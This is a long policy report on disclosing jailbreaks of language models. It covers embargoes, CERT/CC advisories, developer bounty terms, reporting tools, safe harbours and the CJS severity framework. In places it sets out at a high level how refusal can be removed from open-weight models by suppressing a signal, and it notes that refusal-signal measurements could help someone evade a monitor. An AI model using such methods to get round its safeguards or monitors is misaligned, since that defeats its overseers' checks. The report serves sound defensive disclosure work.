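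Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the published examples of features came from too narrow a collection. The researchers had named the features using examples from an internal collection, but the examples they published came from an open-source one. Some features seemed to respond specifically to requests about making bombs, when they also responded to usernames containing the word "bomb" or to a harmless question about slang. A reader who checked the published examples would have found apparent evidence against the team's interpretation and could not have known that the examples were at fault.

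The same follow-up contains a partial remedy. The team examined a failed jailbreak, expecting it to be an intermediate case between a direct request and the successful jailbreak. The internal trace suggested that the model was refusing regardless of what the user wanted to do with the bomb. If so, it should also refuse a similarly disguised question about how to detect a bomb. It did, although it answered the undisguised version of that question.

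Anyone with ordinary access to the model could have tested that prediction while the model was available. An explanation of a closed model becomes more credible when it predicts something surprising that outsiders can check, preferably with harmless questions. But the test supported only part of the explanation. The trace did not show why the model refused in the first place, because much of the influence came from activity the tracing method couldn't interpret.

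Public tools let researchers test the tracing method on other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended the tracing work. Such replication can show that the method works, but it can't confirm a particular claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Does access on request work in practice?

Access on request could reduce many of these drawbacks, but there is little evidence that it does. Neither DeLeeuw nor Owiredu-Ashley reports how many people asked for the withheld material, how many received it or how long they waited. Readers can therefore judge the arrangements only by their design, and each has a different weakness.

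An attestation takes little work for the researcher or the author, but it admits anyone willing to sign a false statement. A personal request lets the author ask questions, but the author needs the time and knowledge to judge strangers. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of the withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers" without explaining who would verify them. An independent author may also change jobs or stop answering messages, leaving the material unavailable to everyone.

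The universal jailbreak's form is stricter, since it is open only to AI safety institutes and affected developers. These organisations are easy to identify and well placed to act, but the rule leaves out most university researchers. Derya and Sunar, who found the weakness in JBShield, would not have qualified. If outsiders often discover that a defence fails, the rule excludes some of the people most likely to use the material well.

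A team could let outside researchers, such as a university group, test detectors against the strongest known attack without releasing the prompts. The researchers would send their detector to whoever holds the prompts, who would run it and return only the success rate. The holder would have to limit the number of attempts, because someone could learn about the prompts by submitting many slightly different detectors. The holder would also need to be stable, so an institute or university would be more suitable than an individual author.

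Some safeguards against error take less work. A team can include in its paper a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents. A later reviewer who receives the file can then confirm that it is the one the team used. The team can add random text before computing the code so that nobody can recover short prompts by guessing. The team can also set a date for reconsidering the restriction, such as when the affected models are no longer in service, though for open-weight models that date may never come.

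Teams that offer access could also publish how many requests they receive, grant, refuse and leave unanswered each year, along with the typical waiting time. They would need to explain refusals briefly, because a high refusal rate might reflect either sensible caution or unreasonably strict criteria. Even a few lines would help readers judge whether other researchers have a real chance to check the work.

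## Who should be told before publication, and can they fix it?

Access on request governs who may see withheld material after publication, but a team must also decide who should see it before. Software security has a settled procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay, called an embargo. This procedure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw and deliver the repair to the people at risk. For a refusal mechanism, whether anyone can do so depends on who controls the copies of the model.

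### How software security handles a flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard and divides the work into six phases:

1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher informs the vendor, meaning the company responsible for the product, or a coordinator if necessary.
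3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor confirms that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a fix, and the reporter confirms that it works.
5. Public awareness: the parties publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy.
6. Deployment: whoever runs the product installs the fix.

The embargo lasts from the private report to the public advisory. If the flaw stays secret until then, the vendor can work on it before most attackers know about it. The danger rises after publication, because attackers can read the advisory too and many users will not yet have installed the fix.

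An embargo can also fail early. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that leaks become more likely as more parties join and the embargo lengthens. If each of seven companies has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. Someone else may also find the flaw independently.

Embargoes need an end date, or a vendor could delay indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires difficult changes, such as revising a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that without such responsible disclosure, researchers often feel they have to go public to force a vendor to act.

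A coordinator is most useful when a researcher can't reach a vendor, disagrees with one, or has to deal with several. A researcher and seven vendors would need 28 lines of communication to all deal directly with each other, but only eight through a coordinator. CERT/CC forwards the report, tells vendors when it plans to publish, and publishes their statements even when they dispute its assessment. It may also brief trusted outsiders who can help with a solution. But CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* lists low severity and shortage of time among the reasons it may decline a valid report.

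### A weakness in one closed model

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note published on 30 January, describes a jailbreak of a single closed model. According to SC Media, which relays reporting by BleepingComputer, the finder discovered the weakness in November 2024 and went to CERT/CC after failing to contact OpenAI directly. The finder therefore spent part of the two to three months between discovery and publication looking for someone to report it to.

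An embargo is most useful in this situation because the developer is both the vendor and the deployer. A fix reaches every user at once, so there need not be a gap between the last two phases of the process.

Deciding when the embargo should end is harder. A developer may block the reported wording of a jailbreak but leave a close variation working, so the reporter should test variations before agreeing that the problem is fixed. Even then, the reporter has good reason to publish the kind of weakness and its measured effect but keep the exact prompt private.

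Outside researchers who report a finding about model internals will usually have evidence from an open-weight model and a suspicion that the developer's closed model works the same way. The developer can check this privately during the embargo, but unless it agrees beforehand to share the result, the researchers may never learn whether they were right.

### A weakness shared by several developers

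CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' services with almost identical wording. It lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other, and records when CERT/CC contacted each developer.

| Developer | Notified | Notice before publication on 25 April | Statement in the public record |
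|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Yes |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 days | None |

CERT/CC's 45-day period runs from the start of a case, so developers it contacts later have less time to respond. X had about a third as much time as those it contacted first.

The record also shows how little a coordinator may learn. According to CERT/CC, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the record contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The other six developers are listed as "unknown". Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the vendor list. Some companies may have replied privately or made fixes without replying,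 but readers of the note couldn't tell which services remained vulnerable on the day it appeared.

If models from several developers share a weakness, the first developer to announce a fix would show attackers what to try on the others. An embargo prevents this by holding all the developers to the same publication date, but that means waiting for slower ones, and each extra week adds to the risk of a leak. One reasonable compromise is to start the embargo period when the last major developer receives the report, and to publish without the jailbreak prompt when the period ends, even if some developers have not replied.

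### A refusal mechanism in weights that people already have

Suppose a team finds that a popular open-weight model depends on a few components to refuse harmful requests, and that suppressing their signal stops the model from refusing. The developer can confirm the finding, train a more robust version and publish an advisory, but can't make people switch to the new version. People who want a model that doesn't refuse will keep the old copy.

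An embargo gives companies that offer the model as a service time to switch to a hardened version or add a detector. But their customers normally send only prompts and can't edit the weights, so a method that requires editing poses little direct danger to these companies. The embargo would help them more if the finding also helped attackers write better prompts. The people most likely to use an editing method run their own copies of the model, and an embargo can only delay them.

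That delay lasts until the team publishes or someone else makes the same discovery. It may be worth having, particularly if the finding would make removal much easier for people without specialist skills. It is worth less when a free tool already produces an uncensored version of the same model.

A better reason to report a weakness privately is to protect the developer's next release. A developer that learns of the weakness before it finishes training can try one of the hardening methods described earlier. Early warning helps the developer, but keeping the weakness secret from everyone else adds little, because nobody can attack the new weights until they come out. If a developer shares weights with testers before release, a report at that stage can lead to a fix that reaches every copy. The developer can also postpone the release.

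| Finding | Who can repair it | What the repair reaches | What the embargo achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in one closed model | Its developer | Everyone who uses the service | Time to repair before attackers learn of it |
| Weakness shared by several closed models | Each developer separately | Each service, once its developer acts | Protection for developers that take longer |
| Refusal mechanism in downloaded weights | The developer, for later releases, and companies that host the model | New versions and willing hosts | A delay in misuse of existing copies |

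For open weights, what the team publishes matters more than when. Withholding code or component locations can keep the method from casual users for longer than 45 days, whereas an embargo followed by full release gives them everything when the embargo ends.

### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, described the channels available for reporting jailbreaks privately. Both have experience of reporting jailbreaks, so they have a personal interest in better treatment of people who do.

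Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks at only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both run bounty programmes that pay for valid reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the terms they quote, OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent.

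A confidentiality agreement can be legitimate, since early publication of a working bypass could help someone build a weapon. But unlike an embargo, it may never end. A researcher who signs one with a developer could also lose the right to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, because these agreements don't clearly allow it. Academic teams may even be unable to publish the paper for which they did the work. Before signing, they need to settle when they can publish and whether they can warn other developers.

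Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks differently. After the US government suspended access to its model Fable 5, the company set up a programme that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. These terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that its terms differ from the weapons programme's more because of outside pressure than because of any difference in risk. The cyber programme still shows that a developer can receive jailbreak reports without demanding permanent silence.

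According to the same essay, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't confirm a fix or agree on a publication date with the company.

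Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. They cite a legal argument from 2024 and OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability, though OpenAI later withdrew its support. This is evidence that developers care about liability, but it doesn't show why SpaceXAI failed to answer one email. That could equally be because its safety team was overstretched.

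### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google relies on the reporting tools inside its products because, it says, fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

The researchers also tried two reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which sends no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both are designed for reporting a particular response and have no space to explain a method that works across many requests.

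*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveys vendors and quotes further reasons from Google's policy for outside researchers. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. The first argument makes sense in conventional security, where the main worry is that an attacker will reach someone else's account or data, but it doesn't cover a user who takes dangerous instructions out of the session and harms other people.

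Developers can't prevent every jailbreak, which is a reason not to pay a bounty on each one, since a company could receive an endless supply of minor variations. It is a weak reason for having no suitable reporting channel, because a developer can still block a jailbreak it knows about and needs the report to do so.

### What vendors' policies cover

In a study released in September 2025, Piao and colleagues looked for the flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies drawn from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36 percent. Another 40 percent ran bounty programmes, and the rest accepted reports without paying or gave only a contact address.

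Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI-specific flaws. The researchers recorded which kinds of flaw these companies accepted:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its service) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
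| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Companies readily accept reports of threats to their property and their customers' data, but are more reluctant to accept reports of harm caused by the text a model produces. Eleven policies are too few to estimate how the whole industry treats jailbreaks, but these eleven treat jailbreaking and model extraction very differently.

The sample includes many firms that build products on other companies' models, and these firms may be unable to fix a jailbreak themselves. Among companies that provide models, 48 percent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use.

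Written policies also don't always reflect what companies do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed AI flaws although its policy didn't mention them, and the researchers couldn't see private programmes. Policies also change quickly. The study counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025, so a team should read the current terms before relying on any published description, including the one from August 2026.

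### Sending one report to many developers

A researcher who finds a weakness shared by several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

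They then built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question leads to guidance on the proper authorities, and the ordinary process stops.
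2. The form asks further questions that depend on those answers. Only six fields are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30.
3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. It uses the affected model and other details to suggest developers, coordinators and databases that might need the report.
5. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report through their software interfaces or official email addresses. A reporter who prefers to handle this alone can simply download the file.

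The tool doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But some possible recipients are public incident databases, so a reporter with a working bypass should leave them out until the embargo ends.

FLARE-AI could have spared the April 2025 reporters some paperwork and might have put all the developers on the same timetable, but it can't make developers respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who date its release to July 2026, value its direct link to CERT/CC but describe the project as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to engage. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers who filed reports on real flaws they had found. They leave the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or better coordination to future work.

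### Can a team report a mechanism?

Most of these channels are designed for reports that contain a prompt and a harmful answer, and a team that has located a refusal mechanism may have neither. None of the named categories in the survey by Piao and colleagues refers to a weakness in a model's internal computation, although a company might accept a report of one under a general heading.

FLARE-AI looks like the best fit. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and they accept every kind of flaw. A refusal signal that someone can easily suppress seems to meet that definition, but they don't give an example like it. They also leave flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning for later development, which matters for open-weight models because a single base model may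 have thousands of descendants.

Even if the form accepts the report, the report still has to reach someone who can interpret it. A security team used to judging harmful answers may not know what to do with cosine similarities. A useful report would identify the exact model version and explain what changed when the researchers altered the signal, and by how much. The researchers could include a harmless test, such as whether the model stops refusing safe questions that sound suspicious. The developer could then confirm the basic effect before asking for more sensitive details.

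An open-weight developer also needs to know whether the weakness comes from its own training or from another company's base model. If it comes from the base model, both companies should receive the report. Hugging Face helped design FLARE-AI and is one of its partners for distributing reports, so it could pass a warning to companies that use the affected model.

### Protection for the person who reports

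Testing a closed model for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's terms of service, even when the tester plans to report the findings. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also write, based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, that such risks lead some researchers to choose less sensitive topics, delay disclosure or share results only with people they know. This evidence can't establish how common these responses are, but they could keep reports from reaching developers.

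Researchers have asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because someone protected from legal action could still lose access to the model in the middle of a study.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to authorise, or provide a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval makes impostors less likely but could exclude independent researchers without connections to those institutions. Appeals are open to everyone, but researchers can use them only after losing access.

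Some companies have moved towards legal protection for researchers. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI flaws included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. However, a safe harbour clause may not help with a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope.

Researchers who study an open-weight model on their own computers need this protection less because they have no account to suspend, though the model's licence may still restrict what they do. They risk suspension when they test whether their finding transfers to a closed model, and that test produces the evidence the closed model's developer would most want to see.

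In 2025, Longpre and another group of co-authors extended the safe-harbour idea into a wider scheme for disclosing flaws, which Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) summarise in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Researchers would use a standard report template and follow agreed rules for testing. Coordination centres would label each report and send it to organisations that had subscribed to that label. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Subscriptions could reach companies that build on a model without the reporter having to identify them all. However, more people would know about a flaw before it was fixed, so the centres would have to check who was subscribing.

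### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to handle the whole process. It would take reports all year round, check submitters' identities, and grade each finding by a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix the problem.

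In the meantime, they want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers can make this change immediately and on their own, and it would remove the worst conflict between current bounty terms and coordinated disclosure.

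The clearing house would let researchers notify many companies at once. Its independence is less certain, because the developers would pay for the bounties and could leave if they disliked its findings. Its files would also be an attractive target, since they would contain working jailbreaks for several leading models.

The clearing house's hardest problem would be enforcing a deadline. In ordinary software, a vendor knows that a coordinator will publish a flaw even without a patch, and users can often protect themselves once they know about it. Publishing a working universal jailbreak for weapons questions would endanger people who can do nothing about it, so few developers would believe a threat to publish one. The clearing house could instead publish that a named model has an unrepaired weakness, how serious it is and how many days the developer has known. That would put pressure on the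 developer without giving attackers the method.

For open-weight models, the number of days until repair would mean little, because old copies stay vulnerable permanently. The organisation could instead report whether the developer had warned companies that host the model and whether the next release still had the weakness. The developer controls both, and outsiders could check the next release as soon as it appeared.

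## How is the severity of a finding judged?

A clearing house could grade jailbreaks consistently only if developers and governments agreed on what makes one serious. They had no such agreement in June 2026, when a disputed jailbreak report led the US government to restrict one of the most capable models then available.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners and considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

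Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic that both models would come under export controls, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

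By Anthropic's account, the bypass was modest. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had released only routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

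A source familiar with the government's thinking, however, told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the report as isolated. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

The official was judging the power of the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what this one bypass had released. Both matter. If a simple technique gets past the safeguards at one point, a better one might reach the dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's comparison could not rule that out. But a government that treats every bypass of a powerful model as an emergency cannot distinguish a minor failure from a major one. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders couldn't repeat its comparison without the Amazon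 report.

### Four axes and five levels

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The framework scores a jailbreak on four axes. The table combines the draft with the outline Anthropic gave in June.

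| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (0) | It works on many different targets or tasks |
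| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (0) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

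Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. For example, a jailbreak might take a specialist in language models a week to operate but produce attacks that would impress an experienced hacker. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. A one-line trick that produces beginner-level material would score the other way round.

An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels:

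- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 3, for example, two extra points would mean nine times the risk. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so a total is not a precise measurement.

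If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level, and assessors may assign a higher one if they think the score understates the risk. Anthropic's examples of reasons to do so are a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones.

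The floor makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower severity level after scoring an embarrassing result. A later assessment can still change the level if it starts from different facts.

### The same behaviour, from severe to none

Anthropic shows how this works with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Its examples imagine that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw:

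1. In December 2021, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbroken model gives an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so the capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes.
2. Today, the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbroken model adds nothing to what an attacker can already do, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

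The model does the same thing on both dates, and only the public alternatives have changed.

A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, because it worked on one vulnerability. Its severity level could still be raised, because Anthropic's reasons for overriding a low total include output of this kind, an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software.

The level measures what the jailbreak contributes to an attack, and it falls to CJS-0 because a scanner would now contribute as much. A company that still runs the old software can suffer as much damage from Log4Shell as it could have in 2021.

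Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should block. Its classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic considers a search low-risk if other models could do it equally well, so more searches will count as low-risk as those models improve. The classifiers still block many low-risk requests as a precaution.

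### Measuring what a bypass adds

Jailbreak papers usually assert marginal uplift in a sentence, but a team can test it by measuring capability gain. The team gives the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to the best public alternatives, then looks for tasks that only the jailbroken model completes.

Comparing only the total number of tasks completed can hide what a jailbreak adds to public tools. Suppose a jailbroken model completes 30 of 50 tasks and public tools complete 28. If only 22 tasks appear in both groups, the jailbroken model has completed eight that no public tool could, even though the totals differ by two. Anthropic's test of the Amazon findings rightly compared the specific vulnerabilities, but a few vulnerabilities from one report can't show what the technique would do on harder targets.

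The quality of the output also affects the gain. If a jailbroken model proposes 100 vulnerabilities and only five are real, an attacker needs an expert to find the real ones. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the attacker still has to supply the judgement the model was supposed to replace.

Most existing measures leave out the comparison with public tools. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) grades a harmful answer from 0 to 1 by whether someone could follow it successfully. A judging model checks whether the steps are correct, relevant and in a workable order. This is much better than counting every answer without a refusal as a success. However, an accurate copy of a public manual could score 1 while giving an attacker no uplift.

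The AI bug bounty programme 0DIN has a scale with a different emphasis. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, BM the share of models, and RT the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works. FD reflects how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that affects four of five vendors, 18 of 45 models and half the subjects, with an FD of 0.8, scores 10 × (0.20 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.24), or 6.5. Under Anthropic's draft, the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 if free tools already offered equivalent help with cyberattacks. The 0DIN score is more useful for deciding which developers to warn, because it measures how far the weakness spreads, while Anthropic's is more useful for judging how much worse off the public is.

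Attack success rate can't substitute for either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) objects that this metric combines compliance, the severity of the output, the cost of the attack and its sensitivity to settings. It recommends reporting these separately, along with a curve showing how many harmful goals an attacker achieves as the number of attempts grows. The curve would help rate findings on the ease axis, since a technique that works on the first attempt is easier to weaponise than one that needs 200.

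FAR.AI measures attack effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials can easily understand dollar costs, and these figures come from outside the companies being compared. They measure how hard it is to get past a safeguard but not what the attacker gains by doing so, which an assessor would also need to know.

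### Publication can raise the severity

A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A team can therefore raise the severity score of its own finding by publishing it, even if the model and the technique stay the same. The severity level also rises if the added points are enough to bring the total to the next level.

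Publishing code may also raise the ease score, since readers then need less skill to turn the technique into an attack. The draft therefore gives some formal support for publishing a finding without its code.

If the capability gain is zero, neither effect matters, because the assessor stops before scoring those axes. Publication helps attackers much less once the developer of a closed model has blocked a technique and its close variations, so the draft does not imply that a team should never publish. For an open-weight model, however, a public method keeps its full discoverability score as long as anyone uses the existing copies.

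Under Anthropic's wording, a technique "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A simple jailbreak that a researcher reports privately fits both descriptions, and the wording doesn't settle which score applies. The full score seems better, because the researcher's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding the jailbreak. Otherwise a developer could give an obvious weakness a low score just because the first person to report it kept it confidential.

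*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers criteria that suit authors better than CJS levels do. It recommends that a team consider whether a release "merely documents a weakness" or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it, how easily the weakness transfers to other models, and whether anyone can patch it. These criteria apply to each item a team might release, whereas a CJS level applies to the jailbreak as a whole.

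### Two hypothetical papers

The following example is this report's own application of the draft, not Anthropic's. Two teams study the same open-weight model, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Team A records the model's refusal signal during ordinary runs and publishes how well the signal predicts refusal, which puts its paper near the bottom of the scale of detail. Team B publishes working code that removes refusal.

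Team B's result depends on what else is available, so it has two columns.

| Axis | Team A: measurements only | Team B: equally capable uncensored models already exist | Team B: no public tool matches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | Above 0, and up to 4 if the model greatly helps experts |
| Breadth | Scoring has stopped | Scoring has stopped | High if the model then helps with many kinds of attack |
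| Ease of weaponisation | Scoring has stopped | Scoring has stopped | High, because the code does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Scoring has stopped | Scoring has stopped | Full score |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-0 | Depends on the total, with a reason to raise it because nobody can repair existing copies |

Team A's measurements don't make the model do anything it would otherwise refuse. They might help someone evade a monitor that reads the same signal, but an assessor would score a working evasion as a separate jailbreak.

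The middle column is harder to accept, because Team B has released a working bypass and receives the same level as a team that changed nothing. This result follows from the zero rule and is correct as a measure of capability, since an attacker who could already download an equivalent uncensored model has gained no new ability.

But the number of attackers can grow even when each one's ability stays the same. When a programmer automated the removal of refusal in late 2025, uncensored models were already plentiful, so an assessor could reasonably have given the tool a capability gain of zero. The number of people making such models then grew quickly. The ease axis measures this kind of change, but under the zero rule the assessor would not have reached that axis. A team planning to release a more convenient version of a known method shouldn't treat a CJS-0 rating as permission.

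Assessors judge each release against the tools already public, so once someone publishes an uncensored version of a powerful model, it becomes part of the baseline for the next release. The first release might receive a high severity level and every later one a zero. Each zero could be accurate even though the releases together made misuse steadily easier.

### Objections to the draft

The framework covers only cyber misuse. A refusal mechanism usually affects many kinds of harmful request, so a team could assign a CJS level to the cyber part of its finding but would have no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons. The four questions would also make sense in those fields, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. A tester can run exploit code on an isolated computer, but nobody can responsibly test weapon instructions by following them, so assessors would have to rely on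 expert judgement.

Anthropic also wrote the draft for attacks made through prompts. It defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, and ease of weaponisation depends partly on the user's skill with language models. But someone who downloads an altered model can ask for what they want in plain language. Such a model can still be scored on the axes, as Team B's case shows, but a developer can't respond to a high score by improving a classifier. Techzine objects more broadly that people can already run altered open models on their own hardware, and that Chinese developers have no obligation to follow an American framework.

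Chris Hughes's newsletter is more concerned with who keeps the score. <br>

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a jailbreak scale run by AI developers to a flaw-scoring system run by software vendors, and predicts the same doubts about its credibility. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer can influence the total beforehand by choosing which public tools to compare with its model. A generous choice of tools could reduce the capability gain to zero. An outside assessor with access to the jailbreak could check that choice, but the draft does not require such an assessor.

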